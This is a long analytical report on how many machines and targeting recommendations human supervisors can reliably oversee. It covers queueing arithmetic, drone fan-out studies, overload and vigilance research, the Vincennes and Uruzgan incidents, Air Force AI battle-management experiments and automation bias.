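The one-person formula overestimates delays for teams that share their work. Suppose 1,000 cases an hour reach 20 reviewers who need a minute for each, which keeps them busy 83 percent of the time. If each case goes to a particular reviewer's own queue, it takes six minutes on average, including the wait. If all 20 draw from one shared queue, the standard formula for several servers gives about 66 seconds, because no case waits for a busy reviewer while another is free. A shared queue is one of the easiest improvements available, but it works only if every reviewer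 can judge every case. If only two of them know the region or can read the radar images, the cases that need those skills form a separate queue for those two.

The formula underestimates the effect of surges. Targets tend to arrive in bunches, for instance when a satellite passes over or an offensive begins. Eighteen reviewers doing 20-minute checks can clear 54 cases an hour. If 100 arrive in one hour, 46 are left over, and with the usual 42 an hour still coming in, the team needs nearly four hours to catch up.

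The Cipher Brief proposes capping the number of priority alerts one person can receive in a given period. If each review takes two minutes, a cap of 15 alerts an hour would limit utilisation to 50 percent. The unit must also decide what happens to alerts above the cap. They can go to another reviewer or wait, but if the system acts on them without review, the cap reduces the reviewer's workload without protecting the people near the target.

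### A thousand decisions an hour

The best-known staffing figures come from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice and helped develop Maven through a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) is the CSET study behind the figure of 1,000 decisions an hour, and is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to one exercise.

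The study compares a 20-person cell with the 2,000 people of 2003, but it does not assign the 1,000 decisions an hour to those 20 people. Army leaders hope "firing units" will make that many. If ten units of 20 people shared the decisions, each decision would get 12 minutes of one person's time. The earlier figure of 72 seconds therefore illustrates the pressure on a single cell making all 1,000 decisions, not the army's plan.

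Even as an illustration, 72 seconds per item is slightly too generous. The 20 people would be busy all the time, and with random arrivals the queue would grow without limit. Keeping them busy 80 percent of the time leaves 58 seconds per item.

Probasco counts dismissing a target as a decision, so the most favourable reading of the army's aim is that most decisions are quick dismissals. If 900 of the 1,000 detections are obviously not worth a shot and take 20 seconds each to dismiss, the cell has more than six and a half minutes for each of the other 100. Mistakes in the quick sort would also tend to be on the safe side, since wrongly dismissing a tank means a missed chance to strike, while a house wrongly kept as a possible target still gets a longer look. But the advantage disappears if the software has already removed the easy cases. With 100 quick dismissals and 900 plausible targets,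 each plausible target gets 62 seconds. An assessment of such a cell therefore needs the mix of cases as well as the total.

The cell's results came from exercises in which units fired at practice targets, and conditions can be worse in war. Soldiers told Probasco that the algorithms performed less well when the weather changed. Poorer detections are likely to take longer to check, and when a team has little slack, even slightly longer reviews can cause long delays. If 27 cases an hour reach one reviewer and the mean review time rises from 2 minutes to 2 minutes 12 seconds, utilisation rises from 90 to 99 percent. The mean time to clearance would eventually climb from 20 minutes to 3 hours 40 minutes.

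### How many machines one person can look after

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can supervise at an acceptable standard. The calculation starts from neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor needs to put it back on track:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one supervisor can oversee seven drones, a fan-out of 7. While one drone works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to the other six before returning to it.

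Seven drones are manageable only if they need help in perfect rotation, because the supervisor has no free moment. In practice, two will need help at once and one of them will wait. Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former navy pilot, and her colleague P. J. Mitchell corrected for this by adding waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits 30 seconds for attention, the number one supervisor can oversee falls from 7 to 4. A drone may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. With four drones, each takes 30 seconds of the supervisor's time in every 240-second cycle, so the supervisor is busy half the time. The queue formula gives the same wait, since at 50 percent utilisation a 30-second task takes 60 seconds including the wait.

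The correction is easy to misuse because waiting time depends on the number of machines. Planners who measure a 30-second wait with four drones cannot use the same figure for eight. They have to measure the wait at the fleet size they intend to use.

Fan-out also measures only whether the supervisor has time, not whether they know what is going on. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the two in a simulated building inspection. From trial sessions, they estimated that each drone needed attention every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones through a mixed-reality headset. The experimenters paused each session three times to ask the pilots how many drones had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

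The pilots' awareness of the drones' status, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Most of the drop came before the fleet reached its calculated limit. With larger fleets, the pilots stopped planning ahead and responded mainly to alerts. One licensed pilot said five drones would be comfortable, ten would be "pushing it", and fifteen was only for a simulator.

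Total output still rose with fleet size. Multiplying the average per drone by the number of drones gives about 200 inspection points covered with five drones, 380 with ten and 480 with fifteen. Fifteen would therefore be the best choice for output alone, but five would be better if the supervisor needed to spot a drone in trouble. Six pilots are too few to fix an exact limit, but the drop in awareness is large enough that a planner should treat a calculated fan-out as a ceiling. Xu and colleagues also treat it as a ceiling, partly because poor links and higher stakes would make real interventions slower.

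### A hundred robots in the field

The OFFSET trials seem to contradict such small numbers, since Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a large swarm. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of ground robots and drones. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

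This was possible because the commander gave orders to groups of vehicles instead of supervising each one. Adams, in an account from Oregon State University, compares the job to a quarterback choosing a play. The commander might order a search of a building, and the software would pick suitable vehicles, plan their routes and send replacements when batteries ran low. On one day the opening plan for 91 vehicles consisted of eight such orders, averaging about eleven vehicles each, so the commander's fan-out was eight groups.

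The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were above the threshold for overload, which is about 3 percent, or half an hour in 17 hours of recording. But the overload came in clusters. When important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, 16 percent of the estimates over 35 minutes were above the threshold.

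The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, while the communications network was failing and the commander was trying to get just 30 simulated vehicles to respond. The number of vehicles did not explain this overload, because later in the same shift the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles carrying out tasks and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

The other commander felt "red lined" on losing trust in the software to choose vehicles. It did not reliably pick simulated drones over real ones, and launching a real one by mistake might have hurt the safety crew in the staging area. The commander had to select drones individually, and so lost the advantage of working with groups when a mistake would have been most dangerous.

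The result is not a reliable staffing guide. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a major part of the job, using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. That average would not show brief visual overload. Stress, which raises the heart rate, seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload, so there may also be an error in the other direction.

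Other people also helped the commander by changing batteries, watching for danger and running the software that passed orders to the vehicles, and the researcher taking the measurements relayed radio messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. The team's "swarm commander" planned the mission without directly commanding the swarm. A ratio of robots to people should include everyone whose absence would stop the mission.

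The most important limitation for weapons is that nobody had to judge a target. The "hostiles" and "non-combatants" were printed tags, which the vehicles read and looked up in a list. One order can move eleven vehicles at once, but each possible target needs its own judgment. One commander might be able to move 100 drones around a town, but could not also decide what they should shoot at. If each drone reported one possible target an hour and each review took two minutes, the reviews would keep more than three people fully busy, and the unit would need five to keep utilisation at or below 80 percent.

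### Why no number of drones per person fits every post

Small changes in the inputs move the fan-out a long way, as these illustrative cases show.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol | 180 s | 30 s | 30 s | 4 |
| The same drones under radio jamming | 60 s | 30 s | 30 s | 2 |
| Very reliable drones on a simple task | 1,800 s | 30 s | 30 s | 31 |
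| Each interaction includes judging a target | 180 s | 120 s | 120 s | 1 |

The same drones can move from the first row to the second within a minute if the enemy starts jamming. A crew sized for routine patrol will then be too small when supervision matters most.

Recent changes in a swarm's size can also affect operators' workload and accuracy. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants had to say what colour it had been and rate their workload. When the swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to report a higher workload than when it had been that size all along. When it had grown by two or four, they tended to report the same workload or less. These differences in workload faded when the size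 changed by eight or more, but accuracy then fell after increases and improved after decreases.

This test is narrow because software would normally report a missing drone and a shift lasts far longer than seven seconds. But it suggests that a supervisor who can manage 20 drones after a gradual build-up may do worse if 12 of them arrive at once from a colleague's sector. Hunt and colleagues consider a universal limit impractical because capacity varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. Capacity also depends on the required standard, as the inspection pilots showed.

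Planners can still set a number of drones for a specific post, as long as they add up all the supervisor's work there. On routine patrol, a fan-out of four drones already keeps the supervisor busy half the time. If each drone also reports a possible target three times an hour and each review takes two minutes, the reviews take another 24 minutes an hour, or 40 percent of the supervisor's time. The supervisor is then busy 90 percent of the time and has six minutes an hour for everything else, including surprises. With two drones, the supervisor is busy a little under half the time. Even two may be too many at the end of a long night, because the calculation doesn't account for the effect of fatigue on speed and judgment.

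## How faster and denser information affects the supervisor

Reviewers skip steps, lose their place and stop concentrating. Their work can get worse when they receive too much information or almost none. The staffing formulas don't account for this, because they count a two-minute review as two minutes regardless of how much else is on the screen or how long the shift has lasted.

"Overload" can mean that a supervisor has more items to watch, less time for each, more sources to reconcile, or more switching between tasks. These problems often occur together, but they cause different errors and need different remedies. For example, hiding half the symbols on a map won't help a supervisor who loses track of it because radio calls keep interrupting.

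### Four kinds of overload

People can hold only about four separate things in mind when they have no chance to rehearse them. Someone watching more than that has to keep looking back at each one, and the more there are, the longer each goes unwatched. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a research review for the US Army, describes an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which participants commanded missiles in flight while messages distracted them. They could handle up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers handled well in other studies. Studies of drones found lower limits, especially when operators did more of the work by hand, so the limit of 16 can't be assumed to apply to other posts. An observer would notice this overload when a drone stops or a track changes course and nobody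 reacts.

When most alerts are false alarms, the ones people miss are less random. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer-security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 percent of them, and reported that 83 percent were false. If the teams missed alerts at random, they would miss about 500 genuine ones a day. In practice, people learn which types of alert are usually harmless and stop opening them. This habit is reasonable, but they can then miss an attack that produces an alert of the same type.

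When information arrives faster, people have less time for each case and tend to skip steps rather than do every step more quickly. In a study of airline pilots that Chen and colleagues describe, time pressure led to quicker but less accurate decisions because the pilots relied on the most prominent cues and ignored others. Participants in the missile experiment often redirected the first missile that would do instead of the best one. That may be good enough when several missiles can reach the target, but accepting the first explanation that fits the evidence is dangerous when a building that looks like an ammunition store could also be a bakery.

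One sign that cases are arriving too fast is that reviewers open fewer sources for each one. At 15 cases an hour, a reviewer may look at the original image, the database entry and the live feed, but at 40 may read only the summary. A commander who tracks only the average time per case would see the shorter reviews as an improvement.

More sources can also make a judgment harder, because the supervisor has to compare each one with the others. Three sources make three pairs to compare, and six make fifteen. In 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic asked eight experienced horse-race handicappers to predict the results of past races from the 5, 10, 20 and 40 pieces of information they considered most useful. Their average accuracy was about the same with 40 as with 5, but their confidence rose steadily. In targeting, unlike racing, one new source, such as a live view of children in a yard, can overturn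 everything else, but the extra information helps only if the supervisor still has enough attention left to notice what doesn't fit the rest.

People concentrating on one question can miss even conspicuous evidence about another, an effect known as tunnel attention. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small lung nodules. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. In a command post, an observer might see the supervisor stay on one display or keep returning to one explanation despite contrary evidence in plain view.

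Supervisors who switch between tasks have to remember where they left off. In a 2014 study, Erik Altmann and colleagues interrupted people who were repeating a fixed sequence of steps. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which people resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled it. A radio call of that length could be enough to make a supervisor skip a check, such as whether there is a clinic next to the target.

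A more realistic experiment shows that a commander can miss critical changes after looking away. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, put 25 military students in charge of protecting a convoy, with three 70-inch screens, a touchscreen table and three simulated drone operators. Twice in each trial, the experimenters took the students away to do another task, then brought them back to make a decision. In one of the two trials, if an eye tracker detected that a student had not looked at a critical change within three seconds, the display drew attention to it. The students performed significantly better with this help, although 88 percent did not notice the cues. Everyone was interrupted in both trials, so the result does not measure how much the interruptions hurt performance. In a working post, interrupted operators would respond later, particularly in the first minute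 after a call or conversation.

Headquarters staff do a lot of this switching. Pawlak (2025) writes in *Data Overload in an Age of Transformation* that the first thing that stood out on becoming a battle captain in the US Army's 101st Airborne Division was the number of chat rooms, message boxes, spreadsheets and email functions to manage.

### USS Vincennes: the right data and the wrong reading

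The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* faced all four kinds of overload on 3 July 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the last seven minutes from testimony and the ship's data tapes.

The ship was already fighting at least two groups of Iranian gunboats. One of its guns had jammed, and the captain was turning hard at high speed to keep the other pointed at the boats, which sent loose gear falling in the control room. The crew were also tracking an Iranian patrol aircraft and their own helicopter. At 06:47 GMT the radar picked up Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, 47 nautical miles away as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both fighters and airliners.

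The first mistake came from combining signals from two sources. Military and civilian aircraft both answer radio interrogation in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner sent only Mode III, and the ship's combat system never recorded a Mode II signal from it. But the sailor responsible for identification had selected the airliner as it took off and left the interrogator aimed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably answered, and its Mode II code appeared on the sailor's panel. The code matched one that Iranian F-14 fighters had used, so the sailor announced an F-14.

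One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter", but the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the frequency they used.

The second mistake concerned altitude. The captain received correct reports until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, at roughly 11,000 feet. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began to report that it was descending. He repeated this in every gap on the internal voice circuit because he feared that the gunboats were distracting his superiors, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. His own console showed the aircraft climbing, and the airliner was still climbing, at 12,950 feet, when the ship fired its first missile.

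Several crew members later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The tapes show the aircraft at that height only 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

The captain had learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and was watching the boats for much of that time. The large shared screens could not show altitude, so checking it meant reading a small display at a console. The captain's air-defence adviser had one of these displays directly in front of him but did not look at it. The adviser was also coordinating air defence for the other ships and talking on the radio, and he had worked with the people making the reports and trusted them.

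A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the altitude reports to "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the coordinator was so sure an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously changed the data to match. But they arrived only after the hearings had closed, and the investigation also offers a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have called out the range, which really was falling, and others may have heard it as altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. The tapes do not show what he was thinking, so they cannot establish which explanation is correct.

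Senior officers also disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield without answering. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report might not have saved the passengers, and the captain's main problem was lack of time. The investigating admiral wrote that the captain might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of tactical information.

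The nearby frigate *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged that the aircraft was no threat and shifted attention to the patrol plane. This suggests that a less burdened crew could reach a different conclusion from similar data, but the comparison is not fair, because the airliner was heading towards the *Vincennes* and would only pass the *Sides*.

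### Uruzgan: hours to decide, and the children still lost

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province, killing up to 23 civilians and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran and families visiting relatives, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

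A Predator drone crew at a base in Nevada followed a group of vehicles for more than three hours. Shanker and Richtel (2011), in *In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly*, report that the crew had to watch the video while keeping up dozens of chat and radio conversations with troops near a village and with intelligence analysts. The analysts included a team in Florida watching the same video. HuffPost's *Kill Chain* describes a coordinator there in charge of two "screeners", the senior of whom was a civilian contractor.

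The screeners' observations reached the ground commander only indirectly. The screeners messaged the drone crew, and the crew spoke to an air controller who dealt with the commander. According to the official findings in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), two children were visible near the vehicles, but the crew led the commander to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Intercepted communications about insurgents massing nearby seemed to confirm this.

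Air Force and Army officials told Shanker and Richtel that information overload was an underlying cause. The number of exchanges makes this plausible, but overload can't be the whole explanation, because the crew had received the screeners' warning about children and disputed it. In the cockpit transcript that the military later released, crew members complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles. The official investigation also found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force.

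Expectation and overload can reinforce each other. A crew with dozens of messages has to choose which to pass on, and a crew that expects an attack is more likely to pass on reports of rifles. Having fewer chat rooms would not have changed what the crew expected. The crew had more time than the *Vincennes* crew did, although it may not have felt that way. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that at 05:31 the commander of a gunship overhead warned that it could stay only about five more minutes without a fire mission. The vehicles drove on for hours afterward. ClearanceJobs' *data overload bogging down military* (2011) quotes a military verdict that the deaths were avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately".

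In Uruzgan, an observer comparing the channels could have noticed that the screeners had reported a child but the ground commander did not know about one, so something had gone wrong in communicating the information.

### Long quiet watches

A supervisor whose system works well has the opposite problem, boredom. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines, and the British psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test that reproduced the boredom of their work. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step a second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half hour at irregular intervals.

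The volunteers missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Most of this vigilance decrement appeared early, which fits Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Mackworth found that alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline. A telephone call urging the volunteer to do better also helped for a while, so tired eyes alone did not explain the decline.

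Watching for something that seldom happens is tiring in itself. People who do it in experiments often rate the work as demanding and stressful, even though they are sitting still. As people tire during a watch, they respond more slowly, make fewer voluntary checks and look away from the display for longer.

People miss targets more often when they are rare, even without a long watch. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search simulated baggage scans for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 percent when one bag in a hundred did. People who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected that many of the misses were hasty key presses, and in their experiment the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. In later tests with more realistic bags, being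 able to correct an answer helped less.

If a review cell receives 2,000 nominations in a day and 1 percent are wrong, reviewers who miss 7 percent of mistakes would let one or two of the 20 through, while reviewers who miss 30 percent would let through six. These miss rates come from baggage screening, so the rates for target review will differ, but a reviewer who did well in training, where mistakes were common, may do much worse in a job where they are rare.

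Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every two or three minutes, but a supervisor of highly automated vehicles may have much less to do. In 2013 Cummings and colleagues ran a four-hour simulation in which the vehicles needed a person's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer, only 1 percent behind the best, was distracted for nearly a third of the time but did well by checking back regularly. Giving supervisors a reason to return to the screen may therefore work better than making them watch it continuously when little is happening. Half a minute of distraction matters little if the supervisor has an hour to intervene, but if they have only 20 seconds, they could miss the chance entirely.

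### From too little to too much within minutes

Automation makes sudden swings in workload more likely because it leaves the hard cases to the supervisor, and these tend to arrive at the same time. A situation that one machine cannot handle is often too much for the others as well.

Suppose a supervisor looks after ten reliable drones, each of which needs 30 seconds of help every half hour. The supervisor is busy 17 percent of the time. If the enemy then starts jamming and each drone needs help every three minutes, the work takes 167 percent of the supervisor's time. After ten minutes the supervisor is nearly seven minutes behind. Noticing the jamming and working out what has changed adds to the delay, especially if the supervisor had been looking elsewhere.

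Average utilisation can hide periods when a supervisor has too little or too much to do. A supervisor who is busy 5 percent of the time for half a shift and 95 percent for the other half has an average utilisation of 50 percent, which looks comfortable on a staffing chart even though the workload may be a problem in both halves.

Textbooks often explain both ends of the range with an inverted U, in which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. The usual source is a 1908 experiment by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who trained mice to choose the lighter of two boxes by giving them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the difference between the boxes was hard to see, but stronger shocks worked better when it was easy to see. Later writers turned this result into a general law, although Yerkes and Dodson did not measure arousal,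 workload or the ability to monitor a screen.

Good evidence shows that people do badly at both extremes. Conklin and colleagues also cite studies in which moderate stress improved performance and overwhelming stress harmed it. But stress, arousal and workload are different things, since a quiet watch can be stressful and an expert can be calm in a busy hour. The curve is also too flexible to be much use for planning. If its peak can move with the task and the person, a poor result can always be explained by too much or too little arousal. The curve is therefore no basis for thinking that, say, 60 percent utilisation is best for a given post.

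Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the flow of alerts to the supervisor's likely workload. Their example is a submarine's fire control technician, who would monitor cyber alerts from a network of nearly a thousand nodes while also tracking other vessels and planning the use of weapons. Software usually selects alerts by their estimated risk, regardless of how busy the technician is. The proposed system would also estimate workload, using data the submarine already records. It would treat the workload as high, and hold back minor alerts, if there were a torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked contacts, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. It would separately estimate exposure to attack, which rises when outside communications are open, and let more alerts through when exposure is high.

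In the proposal, "connectedness" means the submarine's ability to communicate. An open link exposes the submarine to intruders but also lets the crew ask experts on shore for help. Conklin and colleagues argue that the conditions that raise the technician's workload also cut off that help. Their rules only partly support this. The rules assign a low load to a submarine running deep, where it is hardest to reach the shore, and a high load to one at periscope depth, where it can often communicate. The argument works best for a submarine that is near the surface in a crowded passage and keeping radio silence.

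The system is a design, and its central claim is that such data can predict when human review gets worse, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They also acknowledge that hiding alerts under pressure could teach the technician to accept whatever the software decides. Another difficulty is that the submarine's depth and manoeuvres would look the same whether the technician had just come on watch or was in the sixth hour.

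### What happens when AI writes the options

In 2025, the US Air Force tested much faster information in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and military programmers had about two weeks in Las Vegas to build and test AI tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and other forces in a fight. The first experiment covered which actions were possible against a given object, the second covered which weapon to use against a target, and the third covered complete courses of action, such as how to carry out an airstrike or protect a drifting ship.

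The first result comes from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The second comes from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* and the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The third comes from Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

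| Experiment | Speed | Number of options | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions, for twice as many problems | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | About 8 seconds for AI, 16 minutes for people | 10 from AI, 3 from people | Accuracy on a par with people; some AI options not viable |
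| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute for AI, about 19 minutes for people | Multiple options; no count given | 97 percent valid for the best tool, 48 percent for people |

The second row combines an official's recollection with a press release. The official recalled about three times as many options, while the release gives 30 times as many, and neither source explains how the options were counted. In the first experiment, the crews worked without AI and then with it on a similar scenario, so practice may explain part of the gain.

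The 48 percent in the third experiment came from people working under pressure. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately stressed the participants by giving them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training. The participants had about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of missiles and jammers, and often forgot or misremembered the details. The best AI tool did not have this problem, partly because its makers had cleaned up every spreadsheet for it. The result is good evidence that AI can cope with a dense briefing better than people can. It doesn't show how either would do on familiar problems, and there was no calmer comparison group to show how much of the human error came from the pressure.

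None of these accounts reports how long a person took to check the machine's options or how many bad ones the person missed, which is the more important gap for a supervisor. In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Even if 97 percent were valid, nine of those 300 would be bad. At two minutes per option, one person would need ten hours to check the options for a single problem.

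Nobody would check all of them, so the software has to choose which ones to show. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes this as the difference between being in and on the loop. With a human on the loop, he says, the computer makes, sorts and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes some final decisions. The person still has to approve the action, so this is a different meaning of "on the loop" from a crew with a veto. But the supervisor's problem is similar, because they will probably never consider a good option that the software ranked 40th.

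The bad options can also be hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude gave The War Zone the example of a plan that paired a target with an infrared weapon without accounting for cloud. Each part of that plan looks sensible, so the reviewer has to think of the weather to reject it, and that is the sort of step people skip when they are short of time.

### When automation lowers workload

However, automation is meant to reduce work, and often does. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, participants had to find and shoot at targets while looking after a ground robot and answering messages. They performed worse when they had too many complex tasks at once. When the robot could do more for itself, they could concentrate on the difficult tasks and step in only when it needed help. According to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's human-factors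 researchers drew a similar conclusion from a 2026 DASH experiment, finding that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's "cognitive resources". The Air Force also collected workload data in DASH 2, but neither experiment's announcement gives a workload figure.

Automation lowers workload if the machine is reliable, checking its work takes much less time than doing it, and the number of cases stays the same, but any of these conditions can fail. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits in the 1980s, used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduced work when pilots had little to do and added work when they were busiest. For instance, flight computers reduced the work of a long cruise, but a late runway change could leave the crew typing new instructions during the approach.

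The new work includes preparing data for the machine, checking its output, working out why it did something unexpected and repairing plans that are nearly right. One DASH 3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's answers as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, so someone still had to finish them.

Suppose a planner takes 19 minutes to prepare a plan by hand. Checking an AI-generated plan takes three minutes, and one in five needs another ten minutes of repair, so the average is five minutes. Three plans an hour would keep the planner busy for 57 minutes without AI and 15 with it. But if headquarters responds by asking for 12 plans an hour, the planner is busy for the full 60 minutes and has four times as many decisions to keep separate in mind.

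The Air Force's follow-up experiment in May 2026 suggests that the time saved goes into more output. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said that one tasking used to take the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time, or about one every ten minutes. The team is not working any less, so a commander who wants some of the saved time to go into checking has to limit the number of taskings as well as buy the tool.

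## Relying on the machine too much or too little

Extra time for checking helps only if the supervisor relies on the machine about as much as its accuracy warrants, which researchers call calibrated trust. The right amount of trust changes from case to case. In the warehouse example, the supervisor should trust the software less when trees or awnings hide the roof.

### Wrong advice, missing warnings and rejected advice

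Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes the first kind by approving a strike on a bakery because the software labelled it an ammunition store, and the second by missing the clinic next door because the map shows no warning symbol there. Requiring reviewers to open the original image helps them catch the mislabelled bakery, but it may do little to help them notice the clinic, because nothing prompts them to look beyond the target.

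The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both forms in 1999 with students on a simulated flight. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer that told them when an event needed a response. When the computer did not report an event, the students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, while those with only the gauges responded 97 percent of the time. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

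Algorithm aversion is harder to notice than automation bias, because a rejected recommendation usually leaves no wreckage to investigate. But rejecting a recommendation to intercept a real missile can still kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which may be one reason policy documents pay more attention to automation bias. The paper counts the *Vincennes* as a case of aversion, although the official investigation describes the crew misreporting a correct altitude rather than overruling a machine's identification.

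A supervisor can rely on the software too much for one kind of target and too little for another. For example, they might approve wrong nominations of vehicles, which the software usually gets right, and in the same hour reject good nominations of buildings because of one embarrassing mistake last week.

### What a supervisor adds, in numbers

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. The supervisor catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the 900 sound ones. Fifty errors get through, and the unit loses 45 sound recommendations. Of the 905 recommendations the supervisor accepts, 855 are sound, which is about 94.5 percent, compared with 90 percent before review.

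This supervisor halves the number of wrong recommendations that are carried out but also rejects 45 correct ones, so the number of right decisions rises only from 900 to 905. Whether the supervisor is worth having therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the recommendations are for strikes on buildings, most people would forgo 45 correct strikes to prevent 50 on the wrong place. If they are for shooting down incoming missiles, the 45 rejections are missiles that nobody tried to stop, and the answer may be different.

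The table compares this supervisor with others, again for 1,000 recommendations.

| Machine's accuracy | What the supervisor does | Errors that get through | Good recommendations lost | Accuracy among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| 90% | Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of the sound ones | 50 | 45 | 94.5% |
| 90% | Catches 80% of the errors, rejects 30% of the sound ones | 20 | 270 | 96.9% |
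| 99% | Catches half the errors, rejects 5% of the sound ones | 5 | About 50 | 99.5% |
| 99% | Catches a fifth of the errors, rejects 1% of the sound ones | 8 | About 10 | 99.2% |

The distrustful supervisor in the third row has the best accuracy on approved strikes of anyone using the 90 percent machine, but makes only 710 right decisions, 190 fewer than the machine would make alone. A commander who tracks only accuracy on approved strikes would not notice the supervisor's aversion to the machine.

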